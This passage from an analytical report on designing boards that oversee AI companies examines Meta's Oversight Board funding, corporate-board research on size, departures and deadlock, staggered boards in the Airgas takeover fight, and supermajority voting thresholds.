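Meta has no direct vote on any member, but it could influence who serves if it controlled the trustees, who can reject the board's candidates. The bylaws give the trustees thirty days to decide but set no consequence for missing the deadline. The trust agreement also lets the trustees, as managers of the company that employs the members, decline to keep someone for another term. Under the bylaws, members who have done the job are renewed automatically, but the trust agreement overrides the bylaws where the two conflict.

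There is no public sign that Meta has tried this. The agreement also requires trustees to protect the board's independent judgment, and a mass dismissal would be embarrassing. But these are only reasons for Meta to hold back, and they protect the board less than if Meta were unable to act.

### Money already given and money still to come

Meta put $130 million into the Oversight Board's trust in 2019 and later promised another $150 million, according to the board. Meta can't take this money back, and the trustees can spend it only on the trust's purpose. The board can therefore rule against the company without risking this year's budget.

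The board has much less protection in later years. The trust agreement does not oblige anyone to fund the board's future operations, and when the trustees ask for more money, Meta may refuse in its "sole and absolute discretion". Meta could therefore end the board by letting the money run out.

Engadget reported in April 2026 that investment in the board was dwindling, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*. It also reported that Meta had so far declined to move ahead with a plan for the board to work for other companies, which would have made the board less dependent on Meta. In May, Meta agreed to add enough money to keep the board running through 2028 but did not disclose the amount (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*).

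The Oversight Board remained active in 2026. In June it issued its first ruling on permanent account bans, which MLex's *Meta's account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026) summarises. In October the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement about Meta's handling of elections. The board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), from the same month, is an open letter to AI developers.

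### Who controls the pool

| | WTO Appellate Body | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| Members who decide a case | Three of seven | Five of about twenty |
| Who can stop a seat from being filled | Any one of 166 governments | A majority of the board, or the trustees Meta appoints |
| Who controls the money | WTO members, through the budget | The trustees for past gifts, Meta for new ones |
| What happens if it can't act | The appealed ruling has no force | Meta's own decision stands |

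Besides blocking appointments to the Appellate Body, the United States held up the WTO's budget in late 2019 until other governments agreed to cut spending on the body. Meta has more financial power over the Oversight Board, since it is the board's only major funder and can end the funding without persuading anyone.

Meta's design is still unproven because nobody has tried to stop the Oversight Board the way a powerful government stopped the Appellate Body. This may be because the board's binding power covers only individual posts and does Meta little harm. A company whose board could delay a profitable AI model would have a far stronger reason to use every power in the trust agreement.

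Deciding in panels protected both bodies when a member resigned, fell ill or had a conflict of interest. Meta's panels also offer some protection against retaliation, because the public never learns which five members decided a case. Appellate Body rulings listed the three judges who decided them, so the United States could point to particular rulings when it opposed Chang's second term.

A larger pool would not last much longer if someone blocked every appointment. Suppose Meta's board had 21 members, the trustees approved no new members or renewals, and the members' terms ended evenly over three years. The board would fall below the charter's minimum of eleven in the second year, and after about 29 months it would have too few members for a panel of five. The Appellate Body, with a third as many members but longer terms, lasted about as long.

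## Studies of company boards: size, sudden departures and deadlock

Each body described so far is a single case, and its troubles may have come as much from the people involved as from its rules. Researchers can compare many thousands of company boards to see what usually happens when a board is large, loses a member or deadlocks. These studies mostly measure results by profit or share value. A board that oversees an AI company may have to sacrifice both, so a board size that suits shareholders may not suit oversight.

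### Do smaller boards do better?

Extra directors bring knowledge and share the work, but they make it easier for each director to leave the work to the others. They may also make directors less frank when discussing the chief executive's performance.

*Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors* (Yermack, 1996) compared 452 large US industrial companies between 1984 and 1991 using Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets. A high Q suggests that investors think the company uses its assets well. Companies with larger boards had a lower Q, even after adjusting for company size, industry, growth opportunities and the shares that insiders held. In an earlier version covering 792 companies, *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors*, company value fell as boards grew from four directors to ten, then levelled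 off for boards larger than that.

Eisenberg, Sundgren and Wells (1998), in *Larger Board Size and Decreasing Firm Value in Small Firms*, studied much smaller boards. Their 879 Finnish firms had a median of three directors and assets of about $800,000. Most had no traded shares, so the researchers compared each firm's return on assets (profit as a share of assets) with the median for its industry. Firms with more directors again did worse. The correlation was about −0.17, so board size alone accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in their measure of profitability.

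Managers of such small firms usually own them, so a chief executive dominating the board at the owners' expense is an unlikely explanation. Eisenberg and colleagues thought that even boards of four or five might have trouble coordinating. But they had no direct data on who the directors were, and larger boards may have included more cautious outsiders. Only 56 of the firms had seven or more directors.

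The main weakness of both studies is that companies choose the size of their boards. A struggling company may add directors for help, or a company with scattered businesses may need more directors and also be harder to run. Either would make large boards look harmful even if they are not.

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008), in *Boards*, argued that the right board size depends on the company. Across their whole sample, Q was highest at companies with very small or very large boards. Q rose with board size among complex companies, which need more advice, and fell among simple ones. The number of outside directors drove the pattern. These companies too had chosen their own boards, so the pattern may reflect good companies choosing suitable boards rather than boards improving companies.

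Newer work suggests that the kind of complexity matters. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Board Size and Firm Complexity* (2025), Loughran, McDonald and Yang summarise their study, which counted uses of 53 words such as "lawsuit" and "derivatives" in annual reports, with data covering more than 75,000 company-years from 1995 to 2022. Companies whose reports used many words about finance or litigation tended to have smaller boards, while those with international business or complicated accounting tended to have larger ones. On average, companies with larger boards had a lower Q, but the link was weaker or absent where the company needed broad advice. Word counts depend on what companies choose to disclose, and the study still compares boards that companies picked for themselves.

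The three researchers suggest that small boards suit specialised and confidential matters. Safety reviews of unreleased AI models are specialised and confidential, but they also require knowledge of security, biology and law that five people may not have.

Banks are another exception. Adams and Mehran (2005), in *Corporate Performance, Board Structure and its Determinants in the Banking Industry*, studied US banking companies from 1959 to 1999 and found that those with larger boards did not have a lower Tobin's Q than their peers. They thought bank holding companies' structure and frequent mergers might make more directors useful.

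### A German law that made boards grow

The best causal evidence comes from Germany, where the law sets a minimum size for large companies' supervisory boards. These boards appoint and oversee the management board, which runs the business. Since 1976, they have needed at least 12 members in companies with between 2,000 and 10,000 employees in Germany, 16 in companies with up to 20,000, and 20 in companies with more.

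A company with 9,900 German employees probably differs little from one with 10,100, except that German law requires the second to have four more board seats. If results drop suddenly at 10,000 employees, the larger board is the likely cause. Jenter, Schmid and Urban (2023) tested this in *Does Board Size Matter?* and also compared large and small companies before and after the law took effect.

| | Companies on either side of 10,000 employees | Companies before and after the law |
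|---|---|---|
| Period | 1987 to 2016 | 1973–75 against 1979–81 |
| Sample | 67 companies, or 104 in a wider band | 38 large companies and 38 smaller ones |
| Change in return on assets | Down 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points | Down 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points |
| Change in Tobin's Q | Down 0.17 to 0.23 | Down 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Main weakness | Managers could stay below 10,000 to avoid a larger board | Large companies may have had different troubles |

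The average Q in the first sample was 1.35, so a drop of about 0.2 is large. The first comparison probably understates the effect of having 16 directors, because 40% of the companies just below the threshold already had that many. After adjusting for this, Jenter and colleagues estimated that a large board lowered the return on assets by about five or six percentage points, but warned that the sample was too small for a reliable figure.

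The study found no unusual cluster of companies just under 10,000 employees, which would have suggested that managers were avoiding the rule. Profitability also did not fall significantly at any of eight other employee numbers where the law required no change. Employees and shareholders each fill half the seats above and below the threshold, so a change in their balance cannot explain the result.

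The drop also does not seem to be due to new directors needing time to learn. It was larger, at 3.7 to 6.3 points, when the researchers left out companies that had crossed the threshold in the previous three years. There were weak signs that the additional directors were busier and less experienced, as one might expect if good candidates are scarce.

Two other results are closer to what an oversight board does. Major acquisitions usually need the supervisory board's consent, and investors reacted worse to deals by companies just above the threshold, whose share prices did 1.5 to 3.2 percentage points worse in the days around an announcement. The larger boards apparently did not stop bad deals. But there was no sign that they replaced fewer chief executives.

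This is a reason not to create 16 seats merely so that a board can survive resignations. It helps much less in choosing between 5 and 9 seats, because the study compares boards of 12 and 16. Yermack's results and the Finnish results cover smaller boards but provide weaker evidence of causation.

None of these studies was designed to distinguish a small board from one with vacancies. A board with seven seats and seven directors differs from one with nine seats and two vacancies, particularly if the company's rules count empty seats towards the quorum. In one test, Jenter and colleagues treated a board as having kept its 16 members if it dropped to 15 for a single year. That is sensible for their purpose, but it excludes temporary drops in membership, which matter most here.

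Some companies also apparently use a director's departure to get a smaller board. The average board of a US public company has shrunk from 11 directors to 9 since the 1950s, although companies have grown much larger, and boards with more than ten directors are much more likely to shrink than to grow. An oversight board can also shrink when a member leaves, provided it reduces the number of authorised seats openly and someone other than the company has to agree.

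### What a departure reveals

Directors often leave companies that are already in trouble, so the effect of their leaving is hard to measure. Eisenberg and colleagues had earlier records for 423 of their Finnish firms. After low profits, more directors left and more were appointed, but boards stayed about the same size. Firms that had changed their chief executive had about four times as many director departures as similar firms that had not, and nearly five times as many appointments. The records do not show which change came first. Still, new chief executives and new directors tend to arrive together, so a board can lose its independence even if no seat stays empty for long.

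Nguyen and Nielsen (2010) avoided the problem by studying independent directors who died suddenly. A company's prospects do not affect when such a death occurs, so any immediate change in the share price should reflect the loss of the director. Prices fell on average. Jenter and colleagues cite the study among several that use chance events to show that individual directors matter. The study is less useful for oversight board design because it measures what investors expected to lose, and they may have cared more about a director's business contacts than about a willingness to challenge management.

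Surprise resignations are different because the director chooses to leave. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz found that companies tended to do worse after independent directors left unexpectedly. The resignations may not have caused the decline, since directors who see trouble coming have a reason to leave before it becomes public and damages their reputations. This kind of study can't fully separate directors who left because they foresaw a problem from those whose absence made it worse.

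Either explanation is bad for an oversight board. If the director foresaw a problem, the board has lost the member who understood it best, perhaps just when it needed to act. Since 2004, US law has required companies to disclose resignations that result from disputes with the board. According to *Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020), 166 directors resigned publicly over such disputes between 2004 and 2006, at some risk to their careers. To avoid that risk, a director can cite other commitments or, as Shivon Zilis did at OpenAI, give no public reason. A charter could require every departing member to report privately to whoever appoints the successor, so that members can speak up without starting a public quarrel.

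Turnover has benefits too. Huang and Hilary (2018), in *Zombie Board*, found that companies' value and profits rose with their directors' average tenure up to a point, then fell. Experience helps at first, but a board that has served together for too long may stop questioning management. This is a correlation, and companies may keep their directors longer for other reasons. Even so, a charter that does everything possible to prevent departures may preserve a quorum but make the board less watchful.

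### Why a board may reject a candidate everyone prefers

Boards often fail to decide even when no seat is empty. Donaldson and colleagues cite a survey in which 67% of directors said their boards had been unable to decide some issues, and 30% had seen a dispute that threatened the company's survival. The three economists built a mathematical model to explain why a board would keep a chief executive whom every director considers worse than an available replacement.

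Suppose three directors must decide whether to replace a weak chief executive. They agree on how able each candidate is, but each prefers a different type. One, who represents an investor, prefers people who sell off divisions, another prefers insiders, and the third prefers engineers. Today's candidate is good but is nobody's preferred type. Another candidate will appear later and may be the type one of them prefers.

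Each of the three directors knows that the other two do not share her taste in chief executives. When a candidate of her favourite type appears, they will agree to the appointment only if that person is more able than the chief executive at the time. If she votes for a good candidate today, she makes it harder for her favourite to get the job later. All three directors reason this way, so they all vote to keep a chief executive they would like to replace.

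The model scores ability from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely for the next candidate. Let *v* be the ability of the person in the job after today's vote, *b* the extra value a director puts on having her favourite type, *p* the chance that the next candidate is of that type, and *δ* the weight she gives to the later period. For the director whose vote decides the matter, today's choice is worth

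*v* + *δ* [ (1 + *v*²)/2 + (1 − *v*)*pb* ]

The first *v* is the benefit of having an able person now. The term (1 + *v*²)/2 is the ability she can expect later, when the board will pick the better of the two people. The last term is her chance of getting her favourite, multiplied by what that is worth to her. It shrinks as *v* rises, because a more able chief executive is harder to displace. Comparing a current chief executive of ability *v*₀ with a better candidate of ability *v*₁, she votes against the better one if

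*pb* ≥ 1/*δ* + (*v*₀ + *v*₁)/2

For example, suppose the current chief executive scores 0.2 and the candidate scores 0.6. The later period counts double, and each director has a 30% chance that the next candidate will be her favourite type.

| Extra value of a favourite (*b*) | Keep the weaker person | Appoint the better one | The board's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.20 | 2.44 | Appoint |
| 4 | 3.16 | 2.92 | Keep |

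The same reasoning can make a board act too readily. If the condition holds, directors will also replace a good chief executive with a worse one who is easier to remove. Donaldson and colleagues suggest this may be why some boards dismiss a chief executive before they have found a successor.

Their main real-world example is Uber, which went without a chief executive for several months in 2017 while its eight directors argued. According to press reports they quote, some people believed the founder and former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, wanted a weak successor so that he could return. One leading candidate, Meg Whitman, withdrew and called the board too divided.

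An empty board seat resembles a very weak chief executive, since any acceptable candidate is an improvement and nobody has to be dismissed to make room. A member of a self-perpetuating board may therefore vote against a good neutral candidate to save the seat for an ally. This might explain some of the deadlock over OpenAI's empty seats in 2023. But the model is about candidates whom every director prefers to the status quo, and OpenAI's directors may have disagreed about who was suitable.

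The model also requires strong personal preferences. With three directors who give both periods equal weight, *p* can be at most one third, so *b* must be more than 3. A director would have to value getting her favourite type more than three times as much as the difference between the worst and best possible chief executives. That seems too much for an ordinary appointment, but a founder who wants the company back might feel that strongly, as might a member who thinks a rival faction would release a dangerous AI model.

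### Mixed boards, terms and the power to appoint

In the model, a board deadlocks only if no majority of its members shares the same preference. An aligned majority knows that it will also win later votes, so it does not need to keep a weak person in the job, but it will choose its favourites over better candidates. Donaldson and colleagues conclude that shareholders do better with a mixed board when personal preferences are weak and with an aligned board when those preferences are strong.

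That advice is dangerous for an oversight board, because a majority aligned enough to prevent deadlock is a faction in control of the board, which is a form of capture. Shareholders may accept some favouritism in exchange for quick decisions, but an oversight board can't serve its purpose if the controlling faction sides with the company's management. The authors also say that their model may understate the value of mixed boards, because it leaves out the better information and ideas that different backgrounds can bring.

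Short remaining terms are a less drastic remedy. A director who is about to leave has little reason to protect her influence over later votes. In the example where a favourite is worth 4, deadlock cannot occur if directors weight the later period at less than about 83% of the present. The length of the term matters less than whether members expect to stay, so a one-year term that is almost always renewed gives a member much the same reason to block candidates as a long one. If someone outside the board decides renewals, short terms also make members dependent on that person.

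A separate extension of the model suggests that a mix of long and short remaining terms can work better than equal ones. Directors who stay on may end up in the majority after the others leave, so they have less need to favour temporary solutions. This result depends on further assumptions about how long each policy lasts.

Who chooses new directors also affects today's votes. Suppose two new directors will join the board of three. If shareholders choose them, no current director can count on a majority. If one of the three might choose them instead, she could pick two allies and control the enlarged board. If that is likely enough, she can accept today's able candidate, because she may get her way later anyway. Donaldson and colleagues find that shareholders should sometimes give directors just enough power over appointments to prevent deadlock. In the version where shareholders can also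 divide that power among the directors, the best arrangement splits it equally among a bare majority, such as three directors on a board of five, and gives the rest none.

This may suit shareholders who want a chief executive appointed quickly, but on an oversight board it would mean that the charter put one faction in control. A deadline after which an outsider chooses who fills the seat would more directly address the motive for blocking good candidates, because a member who blocked one would lose the choice to the outsider instead of keeping it for later. The deadline would work only if members could not predict that the outsider would favour their side. The model does not include such a rule, so this is an inference from how the deadlock arises.

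Evidence for the model is indirect. Several studies link diverse boards with slower changes of policy, which is consistent with the model, but Donaldson and colleagues acknowledge that resentment between directors could produce the same pattern. Boards rarely publish their votes, but companies in China must disclose when independent directors dissent. Researchers could use those records to test whether directors with more time left to serve block more candidates.

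### Steady decisions and rare emergencies

An oversight board might go years without needing to overrule anyone and then have to stop a product within days. Profit and share value are poor measures of how well it would do that. Holding back a lucrative AI model for three months would probably lower both, even if the delay prevented a disaster. A board that never interfered could score very well on both measures until a disaster happened.

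The spread of results may therefore be more informative than the average. Cheng (2008), in *Board size and the variability of corporate performance*, found that companies with larger boards had steadier share returns, profits and Tobin's Q. They also spent less on research and made fewer acquisitions and restructurings. He attributes this to larger groups having to compromise more to reach agreement, which makes their decisions less extreme. Companies that were already stable might also have chosen larger boards, so this finding, like most of the others, is a correlation.

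Averaging more members' estimates can make a board's decisions steadier. Suppose nine members independently estimate the risk of a new model, with errors of similar size, and the board acts on their average. If four leave, the variance of that average rises by 80% and its typical error by about a third. The loss is smaller if the members share the same blind spots, because the four who left were then adding little to the other five's estimates. Cheng compared companies with different boards rather than the same board before and after departures, so his results do not show that losing members makes decisions more variable.

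Steadiness can be a drawback in an oversight board, because the board may need to make an extreme decision, such as stopping a release or dismissing a chief executive. A group that has to compromise may settle for extra monitoring when the right answer is to stop. This reluctance favours the company if the board holds only a veto, but it protects the public if the company needs the board's approval, provided that members who disagree leave the model unreleased instead of bargaining their way to a partial release.

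This is another reason to make it easier to stop a model than to approve one. For example, a small group could be allowed to impose a short halt that the full board can lift within days.

Cheng's measures also capture ordinary ups and downs, such as those in monthly share returns, rather than the rare event an AI board exists to handle. Even 75,000 company-years may contain few cases in which a board had to stop its own company from seriously harming outsiders, and those few would barely affect profits averaged over the whole sample.

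## Staggered terms and supermajority clauses in listed companies

A board can lose its independence even with every seat filled, if someone who wants control wins enough elections. Many listed companies have made that slow or difficult. Some stagger their directors' terms, so shareholders elect only a third of the board each year. Others require a supermajority of shareholders to remove directors or to change the rules that protect them. AI companies can use the same devices against capture, and Anthropic plans to stagger its board. But both devices also protect directors who perform badly, so investors and economists have argued over them for decades.

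### Two elections for a majority

Suppose a nine-seat board has three groups of three directors, and one group's terms end each year. An investor who wins every election has three seats after the first and six, a majority, after the second. Winning that majority takes a little over a year if the first election is about to happen, and nearly two years if the investor has just missed one. If all nine directors had one-year terms, the investor could win the whole board in one election.

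Departures between elections can undo this protection. After the first election, the investor's allies have three seats and the old directors have six. If two old directors resign and the investor can choose their successors, the investor controls five of the nine seats without a second election. If the remaining directors choose instead, the four old ones can outvote the three newcomers and fill both seats with their own allies.

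Board terms stay staggered if directors who replace early leavers serve only the rest of their predecessors' terms. Suppose instead that three directors leave early in the same year that three others finish their terms, and all six replacements get full three-year terms. Those six seats will be up for election together three years later, and a single election will decide who controls the board.

An investor might try to bypass the elections by buying most of the shares. Directors can block this with a "poison pill", which lets all the other shareholders buy new shares very cheaply if anyone acquires more than a set percentage of the shares, typically 10% to 20%, without the board's approval. This shrinks the buyer's stake and makes the takeover too expensive to finish.

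Any board can adopt a poison pill without asking shareholders (Daines, Li and Wang, 2021, *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?*). Directors can also cancel the pill, so a bidder needs a board willing to do that. How long a company can resist a bid therefore depends mainly on how quickly shareholders can replace its directors.

### Airgas against Air Products

Airgas, which sold industrial gases, had all of these defences. It had nine staggered seats and a pill that took effect at 15% ownership. Its charter let shareholders remove a director without cause only if 67% of all shares voted for it. Air Products, another gas company, offered to buy Airgas for $60 a share in October 2009. Airgas's directors thought the price far too low and refused to negotiate, so Air Products made its offer directly to the shareholders in February 2010.

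Air Products won the first election, at the annual meeting in September 2010. Each of its three nominees received about 46.7 million votes, while the three sitting directors received between 22.7 and 26.5 million. Peter McCausland, Airgas's founder and chief executive, lost his seat, but eight days later the board added a tenth seat and appointed him to it. Directors who can add seats can reverse part of an election, so a charter that relies on staggered terms should also fix the size of the board.

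Air Products also proposed a bylaw moving the annual meeting to January, which would have put three more seats to a vote only four months after the first three. The bylaw received 51.9% of the votes cast, but this was only 45.8% of all shares. The charter required 67% of all shares for any bylaw that conflicted with the rules on directors' terms. At that day's turnout, this would have been about 76% of the votes cast.

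In *Airgas, Inc. v. Air Products and Chemicals, Inc.*, Chandler (2010) upheld the bylaw for the Delaware Court of Chancery as consistent with the charter. Under the charter, a director's term ended at the annual meeting in the third year after the director's election, but the charter did not specify how far apart the meetings had to be. Chandler found the wording ambiguous and resolved the doubt in favour of shareholders' voting rights.

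The Delaware Supreme Court reversed him less than seven weeks later. Ridgely (2010), in *Airgas, Inc. v. Air Products and Chemicals, Inc.*, agreed that the wording was ambiguous but looked at how other companies interpreted similar wording. Of 58 large Delaware companies that used it, 46 told shareholders that directors served three-year terms. Air Products described its own board that way. Cutting the terms by eight months therefore amounted to removing the directors, which needed a 67% vote. Stating the length of a term in years in the charter could have avoided the dispute.

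In December Air Products raised its offer to $70, which it called final, and pressed the Court of Chancery to make Airgas's directors cancel the pill. Chandler (2011), in *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc.*, refused. He thought the pill had already served its purpose and that most shareholders would probably sell at $70. But under Delaware precedent, directors who honestly and reasonably consider a bid too low can keep a pill, as long as the bidder has a realistic chance of eventually winning control of the board.

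Air Products could have called a special meeting to remove the whole board, but removal again required 67% of all shares. Airgas's directors and officers held about 11%, and another 12% had not voted in September. Air Products owned 2%, so it needed 65 of the remaining 75 percentage points, or more than 85% of the independent shares likely to vote. A witness who had worked on such contests for 46 years could not recall anyone winning by that margin.

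The alternative was to wait about eight months for the next annual meeting and win three more seats with a simple majority of votes cast. Chandler thought Air Products could do that, so he held that the defences delayed a takeover without preventing it. Yet he knew of no bidder that had won two such elections, and Air Products had already decided not to wait. A delay can defeat an outsider who has to pay for it. An AI company's founders or largest investors might be more patient, because they will still be there after two elections.

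The three seats Air Products had won didn't help it much either. It had promised shareholders that its nominees would consider the offer without bias. Once on the board, they asked for their own lawyers and another financial adviser, then agreed with the other directors that $70 was too low. One of them told his colleagues, "We have to protect the pill."

New members with good information and independent advice may therefore disappoint the people who chose them. But Chandler pointed out that Air Products could have nominated people who promised to remove the poison pill. Someone trying to capture an oversight board would probably choose more carefully than Air Products did.

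### Do staggered boards harm shareholders?

Both sides of the academic dispute agree that staggered boards can obstruct takeovers. In 2002 the law professors Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian called them the most powerful takeover defence then in use. They argued that once directors had lost one election over a bid, courts should stop them from blocking the bid. Their proposal covered only boards that a bidder needed two annual meetings to replace. Formally, Airgas's board fell outside it, because holders of 67% of the shares could remove all the directors at once.

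In a 2005 study, Bebchuk and the economist Alma Cohen found that companies with staggered boards had a lower Tobin's Q, but only where the charter required staggering. Staggering set out in the bylaws had no significant effect, probably because shareholders could repeal it on their own. *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (Amihud, Schmid and Davidoff Solomon, 2018) later found that staggered boards had no significant effect on company value. Staggered terms would give an oversight board little protection if its appointer could repeal them.

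Other researchers doubted that takeovers could explain so large a difference. Bates, Becher and Lemmon estimated that removing the deterrent effect of staggered boards would raise companies' value by only 1.1%. They also found that bidders' share prices reacted 2.7% worse when the target had a staggered board, which suggests that directors with more time to resist got better terms for their shareholders.

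Struggling companies may also be more likely to have staggered boards. Directors who think the share price is temporarily low have a reason to adopt one, so that nobody can buy the company cheaply. Low value would then be a cause of staggered boards rather than a result.

Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017), in *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited*, compared companies with their own past, which removes lasting differences between companies, such as one having always been badly run. Their matched sample covered 3,076 companies from 1978 to 2015. Value tended to rise after a company staggered its board and fall after it stopped. The link between staggered boards and value was positive for companies that innovated or depended heavily on relationships with people such as employees and suppliers.

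This method still assumes that a company's hidden characteristics stay the same. Amihud and colleagues thought that unlikely over several decades, and tested both earlier results on up to 2,961 companies from 1990 to 2013. When they split the period in two and followed companies within each part, the positive effect was no longer significant. The negative effect also disappeared as they adjusted for more differences between companies:

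| What the comparison adjusts for | Estimated effect of a staggered board on Tobin's Q | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| The characteristics that Bebchuk and Cohen used | −2.3% | Yes |
| Ten more, including sales growth, debt and profit margin | −1.5% | No |
| All of these, plus other provisions that protect managers | 0.0% | No |

They concluded that staggering helps some companies, harms others and has no significant effect on average. Cremers, Sepe and a co-author replied that the tests had poor statistical power and could easily miss a real effect. This is a reasonable worry about the split sample, since each half contains fewer companies that changed their boards. The other side answered in *Is the Staggered Board Debate Really Settled?*, and the two sides remained far apart.

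The Airgas rulings provided a cleaner test. In 2010, the Court of Chancery's decision made some Delaware companies' staggered boards easier to defeat, until the Supreme Court reversed it less than seven weeks later. In *How do staggered boards affect shareholder value?* (2013), Cohen and Wang compared share prices around the two rulings and concluded that investors thought staggered boards lowered value. They stood by that conclusion in *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value* (2017). The effect came mainly from large companies, such as those worth over $1 billion. But share price changes over a few days reflect what investors expect, and investors may be wrong about the long run.

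### The Massachusetts law of 1990

The best evidence on long-term effects comes from a law that gave companies staggered boards whether or not their shareholders wanted them. In March 1990 BTR, a British company, made a hostile bid for Norton, a Massachusetts maker of sandpaper and ceramics. Norton's managers asked the state legislature for help. A month later, in an emergency session that only a handful of representatives attended, it staggered the boards of all companies incorporated in Massachusetts. Less than two weeks after the governor signed the law, Norton agreed to sell itself to a French company for more than BTR had offered.

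Daines and colleagues compared 57 Massachusetts companies that the law affected with 114 similar companies from other states, using data from 1984 to 1997. The two groups had nearly the same Tobin's Q before the law. Over the next seven years, it rose by an average of 14.3% at the Massachusetts companies relative to the others. The Massachusetts companies also invested more, obtained more patents and became more profitable. The gains came mainly from companies that were young or spent heavily on research. Outsiders find such companies hard to value, so managers may avoid long projects if shareholders can dismiss them before the results appear.

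About half of the 57 companies were in information technology, which boomed in the 1990s. The researchers tried to allow for this by matching companies within industries and ending the study period before the height of the boom. They also included 16 companies whose boards had opted out of the law, because those boards could opt back in at any time. Cremers and colleagues examined the same law and found a gain among Massachusetts companies in general, but not specifically among those whose boards the law had newly staggered.

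The result may also not apply to big companies, since most of the 57 were small. Comparing the largest listed companies, Daines and colleagues found that staggered boards were associated with higher value in young companies that were hard to assess and lower value in mature ones. This could explain why Cohen and Wang found that investors in large companies disliked staggered boards.

A leading AI company is young and spends heavily on research, but it may also be worth far more than $1 billion, so these results have conflicting implications for it. They also concern boards that shield managers from shareholders, whereas an oversight board has to supervise those managers. Daines and colleagues cite earlier research that linked staggered boards with weaker monitoring. Supporters of staggered boards argue that longer terms give directors more power to discipline a chief executive. Both may be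 true, because a secure seat protects conscientious directors who resist pressure as well as lazy ones who ignore it.

Investors mostly oppose staggered boards. Their proposals to end them have won more than 80% of votes cast in recent years. A Harvard Law School project that represented large investors targeted 129 big companies, and 121 of them gave up their staggered boards. The number of S&P 500 companies with staggered boards fell from 300 in 2000 to 54 in 2020. By contrast, Cremers and Sepe, in *The Shareholder Value of Empowered Boards*, propose making staggered boards close to mandatory. A company could opt out only if its board suggested it and holders of two thirds of the shares agreed.

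### What supermajority clauses protect

In 2009 Bebchuk, Cohen and Allen Ferrell included two supermajority clauses in an "entrenchment index", a count of six provisions that protect directors and managers:

- a staggered board
- a poison pill
- a "golden parachute", which pays executives well if they lose their jobs in a takeover
- limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws
- a supermajority requirement for mergers
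- a supermajority requirement for changes to the charter

Companies with more of these provisions had lower values, but the three researchers warned that this did not prove the provisions were the cause. Amihud and colleagues found the same pattern after leaving out staggered boards: each additional provision was associated with a Tobin's Q about 2% to 3% lower. This puzzled them because the other provisions do little to stop a takeover, and they suggested that poorly performing boards may be more likely to adopt them. Because the index combines supermajority clauses with poison pills and golden parachutes, it cannot isolate the effect of a supermajority clause.

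Supermajority clauses may matter little in takeovers, partly because a bidder who wins control of the board can often get round them. Airgas's charter required 67% of all shares to approve a merger with anyone who owned 20% or more of the company, unless a majority of the disinterested directors approved the merger. A supermajority clause in an oversight charter would be similarly weak if a captured board could waive it.

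### When staying away counts as voting no

The opposite problem is a clause so strong that nobody can change it, even when almost everyone wants to. That happened to many American companies after a change in the rules for brokers.

Most investors hold their shares through brokers, and many never send voting instructions. For years brokers could vote those shares themselves on proposals that regulators considered routine, and they usually supported management. On 25 January 2012 the New York Stock Exchange told brokers that they could no longer do this for corporate governance proposals, even those that management supported. These included proposals to end staggered boards and remove supermajority requirements, according to the CFA Institute (2012). National Law Review's *Public Company Control Alert* (2012) explained that the change took effect at once and also covered shares that members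 of the exchange held in companies listed elsewhere.

The exchange stopped brokers from voting without investors' instructions in order to protect investors. In *Frozen Charters*, the legal scholar Scott Hirst showed that this also left many companies unable to change important parts of their charters. He found that more than fifty amendments had failed despite support from the board and an overwhelming majority of voting shareholders, and that hundreds more companies were in the same position. At the oil refiner Phillips 66, for example, an amendment failed even though more than 98% of the votes cast were in favor.

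These amendments failed because the charters set their thresholds as a share of all votes that shareholders could cast, so a vote not cast had the same effect as a vote against. The share of cast votes an amendment needs is the threshold divided by the turnout. At 80% turnout, for example, a two-thirds threshold requires 83% of the votes cast. The table shows how quickly this requirement rises as turnout falls.

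| Turnout | Support needed among votes cast: half of all votes | Two thirds of all votes | 80% of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 90% | 56% | 74% | 89% |
| 80% | 63% | 83% | 100% |
| 70% | 71% | 95% | Impossible |
| 60% | 83% | Impossible | Impossible |

Some listed companies had been able to amend their charters because brokers voted the shares of shareholders who did not vote. The stock exchange ended those broker votes in a single day, and the companies could no longer reach the threshold for an amendment, even though nobody had raised it. Empty seats have the same effect on a board that needs a fixed number of votes. But an empty seat is easy to see, while a company may not learn that it can't amend its charter until an amendment fails.

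Low turnout also makes a small group of opponents more powerful. If all Airgas shareholders had voted, opponents would have needed just over 33% of all shares to block a proposal that required 67%. With 12% absent, they needed only just over 21%, and the directors and officers whose jobs were at stake already held 11%. A higher threshold makes this worse. A shareholder vote to end Anthropic's Trust reportedly requires 85%. If that means 85% of all votes, including those not cast, absences of just over 15% would defeat the proposal even if nobody voted against it.

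A founder may want a supermajority clause to make it hard for shareholders to abolish an oversight body when they would profit from its absence. But the same clause often applies to corrections too. If a charter sets a quorum too high or leaves out a rule for empty seats, the people who discover the mistake may be unable to fix it. Lowering the threshold usually takes the same supermajority.

Counting only votes cast would solve the turnout problem, but a handful of voters could then rewrite the charter while other shareholders weren't paying attention. A minimum turnout helps guard against this, but it gives opponents a reason not to vote. Suppose an amendment needs two thirds of votes cast and a turnout of at least 60%. Holders of 55% of all votes support it and holders of 10% oppose it. If both groups vote and no one else does, turnout is 65% and the amendment passes with about 85% of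 votes cast. If the opponents don't vote, turnout is 55% and the amendment fails.

A minimum number of votes in favour works better. If an amendment needs two thirds of votes cast and at least 40% of all votes, opponents gain nothing by staying away, because the 55% in favour meets the minimum whether or not they vote. However, holders of 40% of all votes can change the charter if few others vote. That may be acceptable for repairing a quorum rule, but it is too low for abolishing the board, so a charter would need to set a separate threshold for each kind of change and specify which changes fall under each.

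## OpenAI since 2025: two boards with mostly the same members

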